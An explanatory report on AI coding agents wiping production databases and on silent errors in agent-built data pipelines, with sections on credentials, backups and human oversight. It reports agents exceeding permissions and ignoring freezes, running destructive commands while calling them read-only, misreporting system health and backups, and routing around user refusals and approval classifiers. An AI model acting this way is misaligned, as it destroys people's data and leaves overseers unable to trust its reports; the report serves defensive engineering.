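Two deletions that came to light in July 2026 involved the command "migrate diff" in Prisma. Prisma manages a database's structure and stores each structural change in a file called a migration. The command compares these files with a real database. To do this, older versions wipe a disposable "shadow database" without asking for confirmation, then replay the migrations in it. In both cases, the agent gave the production database's address for the shadow database.

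The first case happened at Wisp, which sells blogging software. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* provides unusually good evidence because the company reconstructed events from both the database and the log of the agent's session. The database's internal catalogue showed that something had deleted and recreated the tables instead of emptying them. Tables that Prisma did not manage were intact. The log showed that Claude Code ran the command at 14:32:39 UTC, and 72 seconds later the first returning user got a new account in an empty database.

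Just before the command, the agent wrote "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Just afterwards, it reported that production was healthy. It had picked up the production credentials automatically, without searching for them, from a settings file in a spare copy of the code. Somebody had left them there after an earlier debugging session. Wisp doesn't mention the state of its backups or how long it took to recover.

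The second deletion took place on 28 July, according to *Incident 1676* (AI Incident Database, 2026). A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live Supabase database of a personal project and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the agent reset all 22 tables within ten minutes, then admitted the mistake unprompted. Prisma rebuilt the structure from out-of-date migration files, so two tables missing from those files were not recreated. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The story comes from a Reddit post, but Prisma's staff confirm that a reset works this way.

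At least four of these five deletions involved Anthropic's models, but other companies' models can do the same damage. *Critical Bug Report*, a user's post on a Google developer forum, describes Google's agent Antigravity, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, wiping a Supabase database while trying to reset an administrator's password.

The table compares the five main cases. A "mistaken belief" here is the assumption that the agent stated or that its actions implied.

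| Case | Mistaken belief | Permission used | Missing check | Backups | Data lost | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The deletion would affect only staging | Account-wide token found in an unrelated file | No delay or confirmation for deletions by API | Ordinary backups appeared lost; Railway also kept offsite copies | Three months at first; none in the end | More than 30 hours; complete by 30 April |
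| Replit, July 2025 | Recreating the tables was a clean fix | Write access to production from a development session | Nothing enforced the freeze | Earlier versions existed, though the agent denied it | Over 1,200 records, later recovered | Not stated; within days |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | The state file listed only duplicates | Terraform with power to delete production | Nobody read the list of resources before deletion | Snapshots deleted too; AWS held a hidden one | None in the end | About 24 hours |
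| Wisp, reported July 2026 | The command only read data | Owner-level password in a leftover file | Nothing compared the shadow address with production | Not stated | Everything in the Prisma-managed tables | Not stated |
| Supabase project, July 2026 | Production could serve as a disposable database | Direct access granted by the developer | Nothing compared the shadow address with production | Partial | 22 tables, mostly recovered or rebuilt | Not stated |

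These cases are self-reported, so they don't show how often agents delete live data. Dramatic deletions attract millions of readers, but nobody publishes the thousands of sessions in which an agent left the database alone, and some companies presumably keep their losses quiet. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That shows the problem isn't confined to a few unlucky people, but we can't calculate the risk per session without knowing the total number of sessions.

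People can disagree about what caused a deletion. In October 2026, Swedish press sources blamed an agent for deleting the finished edit of a television season. The broadcaster's investigation attributed the loss to "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

### Why written instructions did not act as limits

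Crane says that both Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules warned the agent against destructive actions that nobody had requested. Lemkin had also declared his freeze in plain language.

A language model receives such rules as text, together with the task, file contents and the output of earlier commands, and all of this affects the command it writes next. The database receives only that command and a credential. If the credential allows the command, the database runs it, even if the rules forbid it. The read-only account in the opening section cannot delete tables because the database itself rejects the command.

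A written rule also works only if the agent recognises that it applies. At Wisp, a rule against destructive commands would probably have changed nothing, since the agent had already described its work as read-only. At PocketOS, the rule the agent quoted afterwards covered destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume is far more destructive than any of those commands, but it isn't a Git command.

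Misunderstanding does not explain every case. Lemkin's freeze covered all changes, and the agent made one anyway. Crane also cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode.

When a database tool blocks a dangerous command, its error message often names the option that overrides the block, as Madden (2026) points out in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, written for Prisma. An agent trying to finish a task can easily treat that option as the next step. Madden links this to a case in which a request about a single field ended with 87 deleted tables. Prisma has a new version to promote, but the observation is convincing and also applies to people in a hurry.

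Crane treats the agent's written confession as proof that it knew the rules and broke them. Wisp recommends reading the session log instead, because an agent asked to explain itself later will construct a plausible story. The other cases support Wisp's advice. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback and Wisp's agent was wrong about the health of production, so there is little reason to trust an agent's claim that it "panicked" or "guessed", and the log of commands is much better evidence.

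Instructions can still help. Collections of incidents understate how often they work, because a prevented deletion leaves no incident to report. But a safeguard that usually works is not enough when one failure can delete a company's records. Crane calls these instructions "advisory, not enforcing" and argues that limits belong in the token system and the services that carry out commands. Approval prompts give a person a chance to stop a command, but Grigorev saw the agent announce its destructive command and still let it run.

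### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its job requires. In the Wisp case, a read-only account would have been enough. PostgreSQL, the database system Wisp used, does not let an ordinary account delete tables it does not own, so Prisma's attempt to wipe the database would have failed. Wisp's follow-up guide, *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database*, recommends read-only accounts and separate credentials for agents. A read-only account would also have protected the Supabase project, but it would have blocked the agent's job, which was to change the database's structure.

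Replit could have enforced the freeze by withdrawing the agent's permission to write to production. At DataTalks.Club, "terraform destroy" would have failed when it reached the course database if it had run under a cloud account allowed to delete only the new site's resources.

A token restricted to staging would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. But PocketOS needed the token to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, the token had to work in production. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are restricted by workspace, project or environment, so one that worked in production might still have been able to delete the production volume. Crane asks for tokens that are also restricted by operation, so that one made for domains can change only domains.

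Making credentials expire quickly helps when people forget about them. The PocketOS token and the Wisp password were both left over from earlier work, and either would probably have been useless if it had expired after a few hours. Railway's newer connection for agents issues short-lived tokens after the user logs in through a browser, covers only the projects the user selects and leaves no token on disk. Expiry would not have helped in the other three cases, where the agent was using access that somebody had given it for the job.

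Limiting an agent's permissions can interrupt its work, because someone has to work out which permissions a task needs, and if they allow too few, the agent stops and waits. Madden admits that many developers hand over production credentials because it's convenient, especially on small projects. An agent that is refused access may also look for a credential that allows more, which is how the trouble at PocketOS began. Agents normally have the same file access as the person using them, so a narrow credential gives little protection if a broad one is stored in a file the agent can read. Developers can run the agent in an isolated workspace without those files, but they have to set it up and maintain it.

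### Separate environments

PocketOS had a staging environment, and Wisp's agent was working in a spare copy of the code. Both agents still reached production because they could get production credentials.

An agent working on a test copy can delete live data if the copy contains hidden links to it, as happened in September 2026. A developer had told Claude Code to make repairs on copies of his files, not the originals. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, one test copy contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleared out the test copy, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the project's local version history, and there was no remote backup.

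Effective separation means that nothing in the test environment gives access to production. The two need different passwords and preferably different cloud accounts. PocketOS's agent could not have deleted the production volume if staging had been in its own Railway account with no production tokens in its files. Wisp says that without the leftover settings file, the same command would have run on a local database and done no damage. The Supabase developer could have had the agent work on a copy first. At Replit, the separation that Masad announced afterwards would have confined the deletion to development data.

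A separate Terraform folder might not have been enough to protect DataTalks.Club, because the agent could still have loaded the old state file from the archive. A separate AWS account would have worked better, because credentials for the new site would have given the agent no control over the course platform. Grigorev is now considering separate accounts for development and production on the new site.

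His saving of $5 to $10 a month suggests the price for a small website. A larger company has to pay for a second set of servers, keep its structure up to date and fill it with realistic data without exposing customers' records. Some faults also appear only under real traffic. To investigate those, the company eventually has to let the agent into production and depend on the other limits it has placed on the agent.

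### Deletion protection and delayed deletion

Deletion protection is a setting that blocks the deletion of a resource until someone turns the setting off. Grigorev has since enabled it in both Terraform and AWS, and either would have saved his database. He notes that a person with enough permissions can still disable both from the command line. An agent with the same permissions can do so too, and an error message may include the instructions. The protection is therefore much stronger if only a different account can turn it off.

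A similar setting on Railway's volumes would have stopped the single request at PocketOS. It would not have helped Wisp or the Supabase project, and probably not Replit. Deletion protection usually only prevents the deletion of a whole database or disk, and in those cases the database remained but the tables inside it were lost.

Toolmakers can protect against some of these commands. Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* introduced a check that detects popular coding agents and requires explicit permission before they can reset a database. In July 2026, Prisma (2026) extended the check to "db push" when the user has chosen to accept data loss. The two deletions described above went through "migrate diff", which sounds as if it only makes comparisons. A complete list of dangerous commands is hard to compile in advance.

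Prisma 8 goes further and removes the shadow database. It works out changes by comparing two versions of the intended structure, without connecting to any database. With this design, the commands that caused the two deletions would not have deleted anything. However, Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop an agent with a production password from connecting directly and running any command.

Delayed deletion lets the command appear to succeed but keeps the data for a while. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so with a 48-hour delay he could probably have had the volume back that afternoon. But the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and a company that closes at weekends might not have noticed until Monday, after the delay had run out. At DataTalks.Club, the hidden AWS snapshot also kept the data, but Grigorev did not know it existed and could not restore it himself. A delay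 on deleting disks would not have helped the other three, which lost tables inside a database and needed a way to undo the change there.

Both measures slow legitimate deletion. Scripts that clear away temporary test systems stop at a protected resource and need an extra step. Delayed deletion means paying for unused storage, and it keeps personal data on the provider's disks for another two days after a customer has asked for its removal.

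### Backups the agent cannot reach

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both had routine backups, and both seemed to lose them along with the original data. A backup is independent only if the command and credentials that delete the data cannot also delete the backup. Railway's offsite copies and the snapshot that AWS support found met that condition, but neither customer controlled the copy or could be sure in advance that it existed.

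Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, with extra copies in a separate storage service that keeps earlier versions of deleted files. He also tests his backups. AWS makes one at 2 AM each day, and about an hour later a program builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program runs a simple query to check that the new database works, then stops the database to save money and deletes the previous day's copy. If the production database is lost again, he should have a recent replacement ready to start.

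Independent backups would have made all five deletions less serious, though they would not have prevented any of them. Crane could have restored a recent copy instead of one from January. Wisp and the Supabase developer could have limited their losses to changes made since the last copy. Lemkin would have depended less on whether the agent was right about the rollback.

An ordinary file storage service can be enough to recover deleted documents. Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, but Baude got them back from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The Swedish television producers had to edit the whole season again from the raw footage because their backup system had failed.

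Independent backups cost money to store and test, and each one is another copy of sensitive data that someone has to protect. They also go out of date quickly. At DataTalks.Club, the backup ran at 2 AM and the deletion happened at 11 PM, so a nightly copy could have been missing up to 21 hours of students' work. Companies can lose less by copying their data more often, but they still need time to restore it, and Crane's customers had drivers waiting at the counter.

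## How can data go wrong without anyone noticing?

PocketOS's customers discovered the deletion the next morning, when drivers arrived and the bookings were missing. Wrong data can go unnoticed for much longer. In a silent failure, the system keeps running and no alarm sounds, but the data or the answers people draw from it are wrong. Monitoring tools mostly check for crashes, slow responses and missing tables, and a silent failure may cause none of these.

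Data can go wrong unnoticed when a transformation (a step that reshapes data) runs but computes the wrong thing, when a repair hides a fault, or when an agent's output later becomes its input.

### A wrong join and an inflated total

A join combines two tables by matching a value they share, such as an order number. If the match is wrong, the database usually still returns a table.

Suppose an online shop takes 1,000 orders in May at £50 each, half from the north of the country and half from the south. An agent has to report revenue by region. Only the shipments table records the region, and it has one row for each parcel. The agent joins orders to shipments and adds up the prices. But 200 orders went out in two parcels, so the joined table lists them twice, each time at full price.

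| Region | Orders | Sent in two parcels | Rows after the join | True revenue | Reported revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 500 | 150 | 650 | £25,000 | £32,500 |
| South | 500 | 50 | 550 | £25,000 | £27,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 | £50,000 | £60,000 |

The report overstates revenue by 20% and shows the north ahead by £5,000, although the regions sold the same amount. The purchasing team sees the total and buys stock for 1,200 orders in June. Another agent divides a £12,000 advertising budget in proportion to revenue, so the north gets £6,500 and the south £5,500.

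Database engineers call this kind of join a fan trap. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (Karayannidis, 2026) traces it to a table's grain, meaning what one row stands for. In the shop, the join changed the grain from an order to a parcel. The paper's example joins revenue by sales channel to units sold by product, which inflates both totals. The query runs and returns the expected columns, and the totals are even correct if the test data has only one channel and one product per customer and day.

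Joins can also lose rows. *DataSage* (2025) describes an agent that had to judge whether a summer marketing campaign had affected sales. One table stored dates as text and the other as date objects, so the join matched no rows. The empty result led to the misleading conclusion that the campaign had no impact.

A query can also use the wrong definition. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, imagine an analyst who asks which region had the highest revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. An agent might use total revenue, include trial accounts, or use the calendar quarter when the company means its fiscal quarter. The answer would still be the name of a region, so the analyst would have little reason to doubt it.

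### Repairs that hide a fault

When bad rows make a pipeline fail, an agent can get it running again by dropping the rows or filling the gaps. Suppose ten stores each sell £1,000 a day, and one day two of them fail to send their figures. If the agent fills the gaps with zeros, average sales fall to £800 and two stores seem to have sold nothing. If it drops the two rows, the average is right but the total is £2,000 too low. Either way, the agent removes the error message, which was the main sign that two stores had stopped reporting. SREGym's agents often cleared a symptom this way without finding its cause.

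Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, found agents replacing missing values with zeros where the correct table left them missing. Mishandled missing values were the main error in only four of the 442 wrong columns they attributed to the agent, though these agents were building new pipelines rather than repairing broken feeds. Dropped rows can be just as hard to notice. Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, gives the example of a filter that removes 95% of a table without raising an error.

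### When an agent's output becomes its input

In June, the shop's extra advertising brings in more orders from the north. The budget agent takes this as a sign that the north is the better market and moves more money there. June's orders are real, so a check on June's data would find nothing wrong, even though the agent's earlier mistake helped produce the pattern.

Agarwal and colleagues propose agents inside a data stack that would add labels to incoming data, such as a score for how positive a news story is, and other agents that would use the labeled data to build forecasts. If nothing marks the score as an agent's estimate, a later agent may treat it as a fact. Luo and colleagues warn that errors in multi-stage pipelines can spread and grow unnoticed, whereas a general-purpose agent's mistake typically affects only its direct output.

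*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tests a chain of four agents. One extracts figures from company filings, another calculates changes and ratios, a third writes a report and the last reviews it. The researchers insert 346 false numbers across 140 questions. The reviewer cannot see the filings, so it can only check whether the report is consistent with itself. A false figure could pass if the earlier agents used it consistently. The chain runs in one direction, so the experiment does not test what happens when a finished report becomes a source for the next one.

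### Tests of agents that build pipelines

An ELT (extract, load, transform) pipeline copies raw data into a data warehouse and reshapes it there. *ELT-Bench* (Jin, Zhu and Kang, 2025) asked agents to build 100 of these pipelines from 835 source tables. The agents had to configure and run the copying software, then write queries to produce 203 finished tables. One of these has a row for each customer and includes the date of that customer's largest order.

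The researchers graded the two stages separately. A pipeline passed the loading stage if every copied table had as many rows as its source. A finished table passed if all its required columns matched a reference answer.

| Agent and model | Benchmark | Pipelines that loaded all data | Finished tables correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original (2025) | 37% | 1% |
| Spider-Agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original (2025) | 57% | 3.9% |
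| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original, rerun in 2026 | 96% | 22.7% |
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Corrected (2026) | 96% | 32.5% |

Many of the 2025 failures were easy to see. The best agent's most common problem in the second stage, for example, was running out of steps. With the newer model, most failures were silent. Zanoli and colleagues report that of the 96 pipelines that loaded their data, 87 failed the second stage. Only six of those failed because tables were missing, while the other 81 produced tables that did not match the reference answers.

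Some of those reference answers were wrong. Zanoli and colleagues had a language model investigate all 660 mismatched columns, and a data engineer reviewed its reports. They attributed a third of the mismatches to problems with the benchmark. For Aruba's economic growth rate, the agent gave 0.0441 and the reference answer was 4.41, the same figure as a percentage. Another column was meant to flag posts by a website's "most influential user". The reference answer flagged two users who each had a reputation score of exactly 995, which ranked them about 306th on the site. The researchers made the comparison more tolerant of formatting and removed 30 columns with unreliable answers, which raised the number of tables marked correct from 46 to 66.

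Most of the agent's own errors were in how it built the query. Of the 442 columns it got wrong, 378 had faulty logic or the wrong type of join. Many of these columns were in tables that were otherwise correct. On the corrected benchmark, the agent got 84% of columns right but only about a third of tables, so someone who spot-checked a few columns could easily miss an error. Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, and newer models would probably do better.

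A pipeline can also work on its first run and go wrong later, because live data sometimes arrives late, twice or out of order. In *ArrivalBench*, Kothari (2026) had eleven models build pipelines for 40 tasks designed to expose this weakness. The models could see only a test that ran the pipeline once, and 86% to 100% of each model's pipelines passed it. Kothari then ran the pipelines on the same records under less orderly deliveries and compared each result with a fresh calculation from the complete log. Among pipelines that had passed the first test, the share that gave a wrong result without crashing ranged from 7.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 79.2% for Codestral, with Claude Opus 5 at 16.7%. These rates come from deliberately difficult tasks by a single author on one database engine, so they don't show how often ordinary pipelines fail.

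One of the faulty pipelines checked whether each sale was already in the stored history but did not check for duplicates within the arriving batch. When two copies of a sale arrived together, it kept both and reported revenue of 675 instead of the correct 425. Kothari had asked for this incomplete check in the prompt.

In another version of the test, a one-paragraph warning about late and repeated data eliminated silent failures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although the results are consistent with a true rate of up to 7.5%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the warning reduced silent failures from 48.2% to 10.5% but raised crashes from 9.0% to 37.0%. Kothari points out that total failures fell only slightly. Replacing silent failures with crashes is still an improvement, because an engineer can see a crash and fix it. Four practising data engineers made these mistakes too when they tried five of the tasks.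 Of their usable pipelines that passed the first test, 57.1% later went silently wrong, within the models' range of 0% to 68% on the same tasks.

A correct answer can come from a faulty calculation. Dutta and Moharir gave a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 questions about databases. Of its queries, 84 ran and 20 returned the right answer. In 11 of those 20, the recorded calculation failed the researchers' validity checks. For instance, a query that lacks a necessary filter may return the right answer only because the data currently contains nothing to filter out. Zanoli and colleagues cite an audit that found error rates above 50% in this question set, so faulty questions may explain part of the low score.

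### Checks that can catch silent errors

A data contract is an agreement about what a table must contain, and software can enforce it. It may specify the columns, their types, the permitted values and which values must be unique. A rule that each order number appears only once would have stopped the shop's joined table. A contract that covered only column names and types would have let it through. A contract on the final report would also have missed the error, because the report had two regions and two plausible totals.

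Khurana's system writes a contract for each stage of a pipeline, and its monitor uses fixed rules to detect sudden growth in the number of rows or a jump in missing values. The shop's 20% growth might be too small to trigger such a rule. An agent can also repeat its own misunderstanding in the contracts it writes, and Khurana does not guarantee that results mean the right thing when there is no correct answer to compare them with.

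Karayannidis aims to prevent these errors rather than detect them. Engineers declare the grain of the source tables and of the result, and before reading any data, software rejects any design whose joins would produce a different grain. This check would have rejected the shop's join. But the evaluation is unfinished, and the method can enforce only the rules that people have stated correctly.

Reconciliation compares a result with an independent total. The shop's payment provider collected £50,000, so a report of £60,000 would stand out. ELT-Bench's row counts similarly exposed tables that were too large because an agent had run the same copying job several times. Three runs, for example, turn 100 rows into 300. One agent repeated a job in 12 of the 100 tasks.

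Reconciliation, which compares a total with a second figure, misses errors that leave the total unchanged, such as assigning northern orders to the south. The second figure also has to be independent, since two totals from the same faulty pipeline will match. Refunds and taxes cause legitimate differences, so accountants allow a margin, and a small error within that margin can go unnoticed.

When no independent total exists, a system can run several candidate pipelines and trust their results more when they agree, as *Data Agents: Agentic Data Systems* (2026) proposes. The system sends outliers such as empty tables back for correction, which would probably have caught the failed campaign analysis. However, if one model writes all the candidates, they may agree because they share a mistake.

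Engineers can follow a figure's lineage back to its source or forward to whatever depends on it. In tests of *SynthCorp* (2026), a platform for creating benchmarks for data agents, a query that returned no rows also left the tables that depended on it empty. An engineer could use lineage to trace an empty table back to that query. In the shop, an engineer could trace the revenue report to the join, and from there to the advertising budget. But lineage doesn't show that a figure is wrong, so someone has to suspect an error first.

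Dutta and Moharir propose a more detailed record of the filters, joins and definitions behind each answer. When the model had to write this record before its query, correct answers rose from 20 to 24, but 11 of them still came from invalid calculations.

Tests are more useful when the agent did not write them. An agent that assumes every order fits in one parcel will probably test its pipeline only on orders that fit in one parcel. Someone who works in the warehouse would know to include an order with two. Kothari recommends running the pipeline again on the same data to see whether the result changes, a test that takes little effort and no special knowledge. Any test still misses the cases its author did not think of, and the errors in ELT-Bench show that the expected answer can be wrong too.

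### Meaning that nobody wrote down

All these checks need somebody to know what the data should mean. In ELT-Bench, one column counted the matches each football team won "in the 2010 season". Football seasons span two calendar years, and the agent reasonably chose 2009/10, but the reference answer was for 2010/11. No contract on column types would catch this, and lineage would correctly show that the figures came from the match table.

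People with full access to the data can disagree as well. Zanoli and colleagues asked three data engineers to write their own queries for the 30 columns with unreliable answers. On average, each pair of engineers got the same result for only 57.8% of the columns. All three got different results for six columns.

Gaps in domain knowledge accounted for only 16 of the agent's 442 wrong columns. That count probably understates the problem in a real company, because ELT-Bench supplied descriptions of its tables and columns. A company may never have written down whether "revenue" includes tax or when a customer stops being "active". Agarwal and colleagues noted that training data rarely fills such gaps. Zanoli and colleagues suggest having several agents propose interpretations and a person choose between them. This helps only when the agents disagree, because nobody asks the person about an assumption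 they all share.

### Why a late rollback fails

Suppose the shop discovers the faulty join in August. Restoring the database to early May would remove the error, but it would also erase three months of genuine orders, refunds and changes of address. The shop would do better to keep those records and recalculate revenue from the original orders. ELT pipelines make this easier because they keep the raw data in the warehouse.

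However, some later work will depend on the wrong figures. For example, an accountant might notice in June that reported revenue is 20% above the bank receipts and set the reporting software to multiply it by five-sixths. This corrects May's total, but when an engineer repairs the join in August, the same adjustment turns the correct £50,000 into about £41,700. The engineer has to find and remove every such adjustment and retrain any forecasting model that used the inflated totals. No change to the database will recover the advertising money or return the surplus stock.

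The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more of this work builds up. Kothari notes that a crash is obvious at once, while a wrong revenue total may not be noticed until a quarter later. Railway's 48-hour delay would have expired long before then. If the shop keeps its backups for 30 days, every backup it still has in August contains the inflated revenue table.

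## Can people supervise a system that acts faster than they can check?

Checking the shop's join in May would have spared people from having to untangle its effects in August. But an agent can make thousands of changes a day, most of them harmless, and a person may not have time to read them all to find the few that are harmful. How well people can find the harmful changes depends partly on their role.

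### Three roles for people

People can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and interrupt it, or set its policy and review the results afterwards. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that human control is meaningful only when people understand how the system makes decisions, can intervene effectively, and bear traceable responsibility for the outcome. If a doctor disputes an AI's diagnosis, for example, the system must let the doctor change it and then act on the change.

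Someone who approves an agent's actions must know what each one will affect and how earlier steps have changed its consequences. Deleting a disk volume is harmless if the agent created it ten minutes ago for a test, but disastrous if it holds a company's bookings. The agent waits for an answer, so the person can in principle take as long as they need, but during an outage every minute of review prolongs the downtime. The person must also be able to refuse, and the system must enforce the refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent then continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit. Manheim and Homewood warn that some organisations include a person only to satisfy a formal requirement, without designing the system to act on that person's judgement.

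A person supervising an agent must know what normal operation looks like and what the agent is currently doing. They can prevent damage only if they act between the first sign of trouble and the damage itself. At PocketOS the deletion took nine seconds. Supervision works better for slow operations such as copying a large table, where an engineer who sees the row count going wrong may have an hour to react. The supervisor must also be able to pause the agent immediately, without finding a manager first.

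Someone who sets policy has to anticipate the situations the agent will face, and someone who reviews results has to recognise when one is wrong. The reviewer has days or weeks, as long as the damage can still be repaired, and needs the power to change the agent's permissions, order repairs and take the agent off a job it does badly. Manheim and Homewood compare this to bank fraud, which banks sometimes discover late but in time to reverse the payment. They also point out that a second reviewer may catch what the first overlooked, but not a kind of failure that neither understands.

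### Why people make poor monitors

*Ironies of Automation*, by Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, makes the classic case against relying on people. It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of the job as they can and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. Usually that means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

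People are bad at monitoring because their attention fades. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An engineer who watches an agent's log all night has much the same job as these operators.

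Taking over is also hard because skills fade. Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it, and they forget what they don't use. They also need to know its current state, and some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it. An engineer called at 3 AM, after a year in which an agent handled every routine fault, is out of practice and doesn't have half an hour to learn the system's current state.

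Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in installing automation because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asking the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't verify them in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Even that is difficult if the automation compensates for a fault, because the fault can stay hidden until it is out of control. The agent that filled in missing sales figures with zeros hid a fault in a similar way.

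Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without looking for evidence against it. Unlike fading attention, it can affect someone who is alert and reading carefully. Grigorev's decision to let "terraform destroy" run looks like an example. Clearer displays don't always help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a new display of an agent's steps helped people find errors faster but also raised their false confidence.

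The half-hour limit applies less to data systems, because it comes from people staring at instruments, whereas an engineer reviewing last night's changes can search the log, rerun a query or take a break. But the loss of skill affects all three roles, because an engineer who no longer writes queries will get worse at judging the ones an agent writes. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields that depend on technology, found that systems had become faster and more reliable but Bainbridge's ironies remained.

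### What people do when an agent asks

The largest body of usage data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It covers interactive sessions with Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

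Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but by watching and intervening instead of approving every action. The technology site The Decoder was less impressed and wrote that these users "don't intervene much more often". The data don't show which view is right, because people interrupt for many reasons. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February was running about five a day and may not resemble other users.

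Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' agents. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of them overall, 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, so involvement was lower where checking is probably hardest. Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked a person as involved when none was, so the true shares are probably lower.

When Claude Code asks for approval, people nearly always give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. For the August announcement, Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

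Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, the drop in refusals over a session fits what Bainbridge described.

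*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever that script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, so a vendor shouldn't assume from a long run of approvals that the user wants to give the agent more freedom.

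### How long the checking takes

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take 16.7 hours a day, about two people's full-time work. If 5% of the actions are irreversible and the person checks only those, the job would take 50 minutes.

Thirty seconds is a reasonable guess for reviewing a simple request. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on how much the prompt showed. A change to a table's structure could easily need five minutes, and 100 of those would take more than eight hours. The 5% is less certain. Anthropic's study of tool calls classed only 0.8% as irreversible, which would mean 16 actions and eight minutes of review. But nearly half of the calls it studied were for software engineering, and an agent that deletes and overwrites records all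 day would probably have a higher share of irreversible actions.

The saving also depends on sorting the actions correctly. Anthropic's classifier first runs a fast filter that blocks when in doubt, then reasons more slowly about whatever the filter flags. In early tests, the full process missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and it wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. The filter alone missed 6.6% but wrongly flagged 8.5%. The table applies these error rates to the 2,000 actions only as an example, because the classifier was judging whether the user had authorised an action, and reversibility was only part of that.

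| Sorting | Actions a person checks | Review time | Irreversible actions nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 16.7 hours | 0 |
| Perfect | 100 | 50 minutes | 0 |
| Misses 17%, wrongly flags 0.4% | 91 | 45 minutes | 17 |
| Misses 6.6%, wrongly flags 8.5% | 255 | 2 hours 7 minutes | 7 |

With the full process, review takes five minutes less than with perfect sorting, but only because 17 irreversible actions a day skip it. A manager who tracked only review time would mistake this for an improvement. The cautious filter reduces the misses to seven but more than doubles the work. Most of that work is spent on harmless actions, which brings back the conditions in which people stop reading.

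In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "tidy up the staging tables", for example, doesn't authorise an agent to delete one that another team relies on. A sorter that relied on command names would do worse, because it would have passed Prisma's "migrate diff" as a comparison. Sorting by reversibility would not have flagged the shop's faulty join, because anyone could have reversed it on the first day.

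### Tiered approval

Tiered approval gives riskier actions more human attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common version in which fixed rules first block forbidden actions, other rules let low-risk actions through, and a person decides on the rest. The paper classifies actions by whether they can be reversed and how much damage a mistake would do. For a database, much of that damage depends on how many tables, applications and people an action affects.

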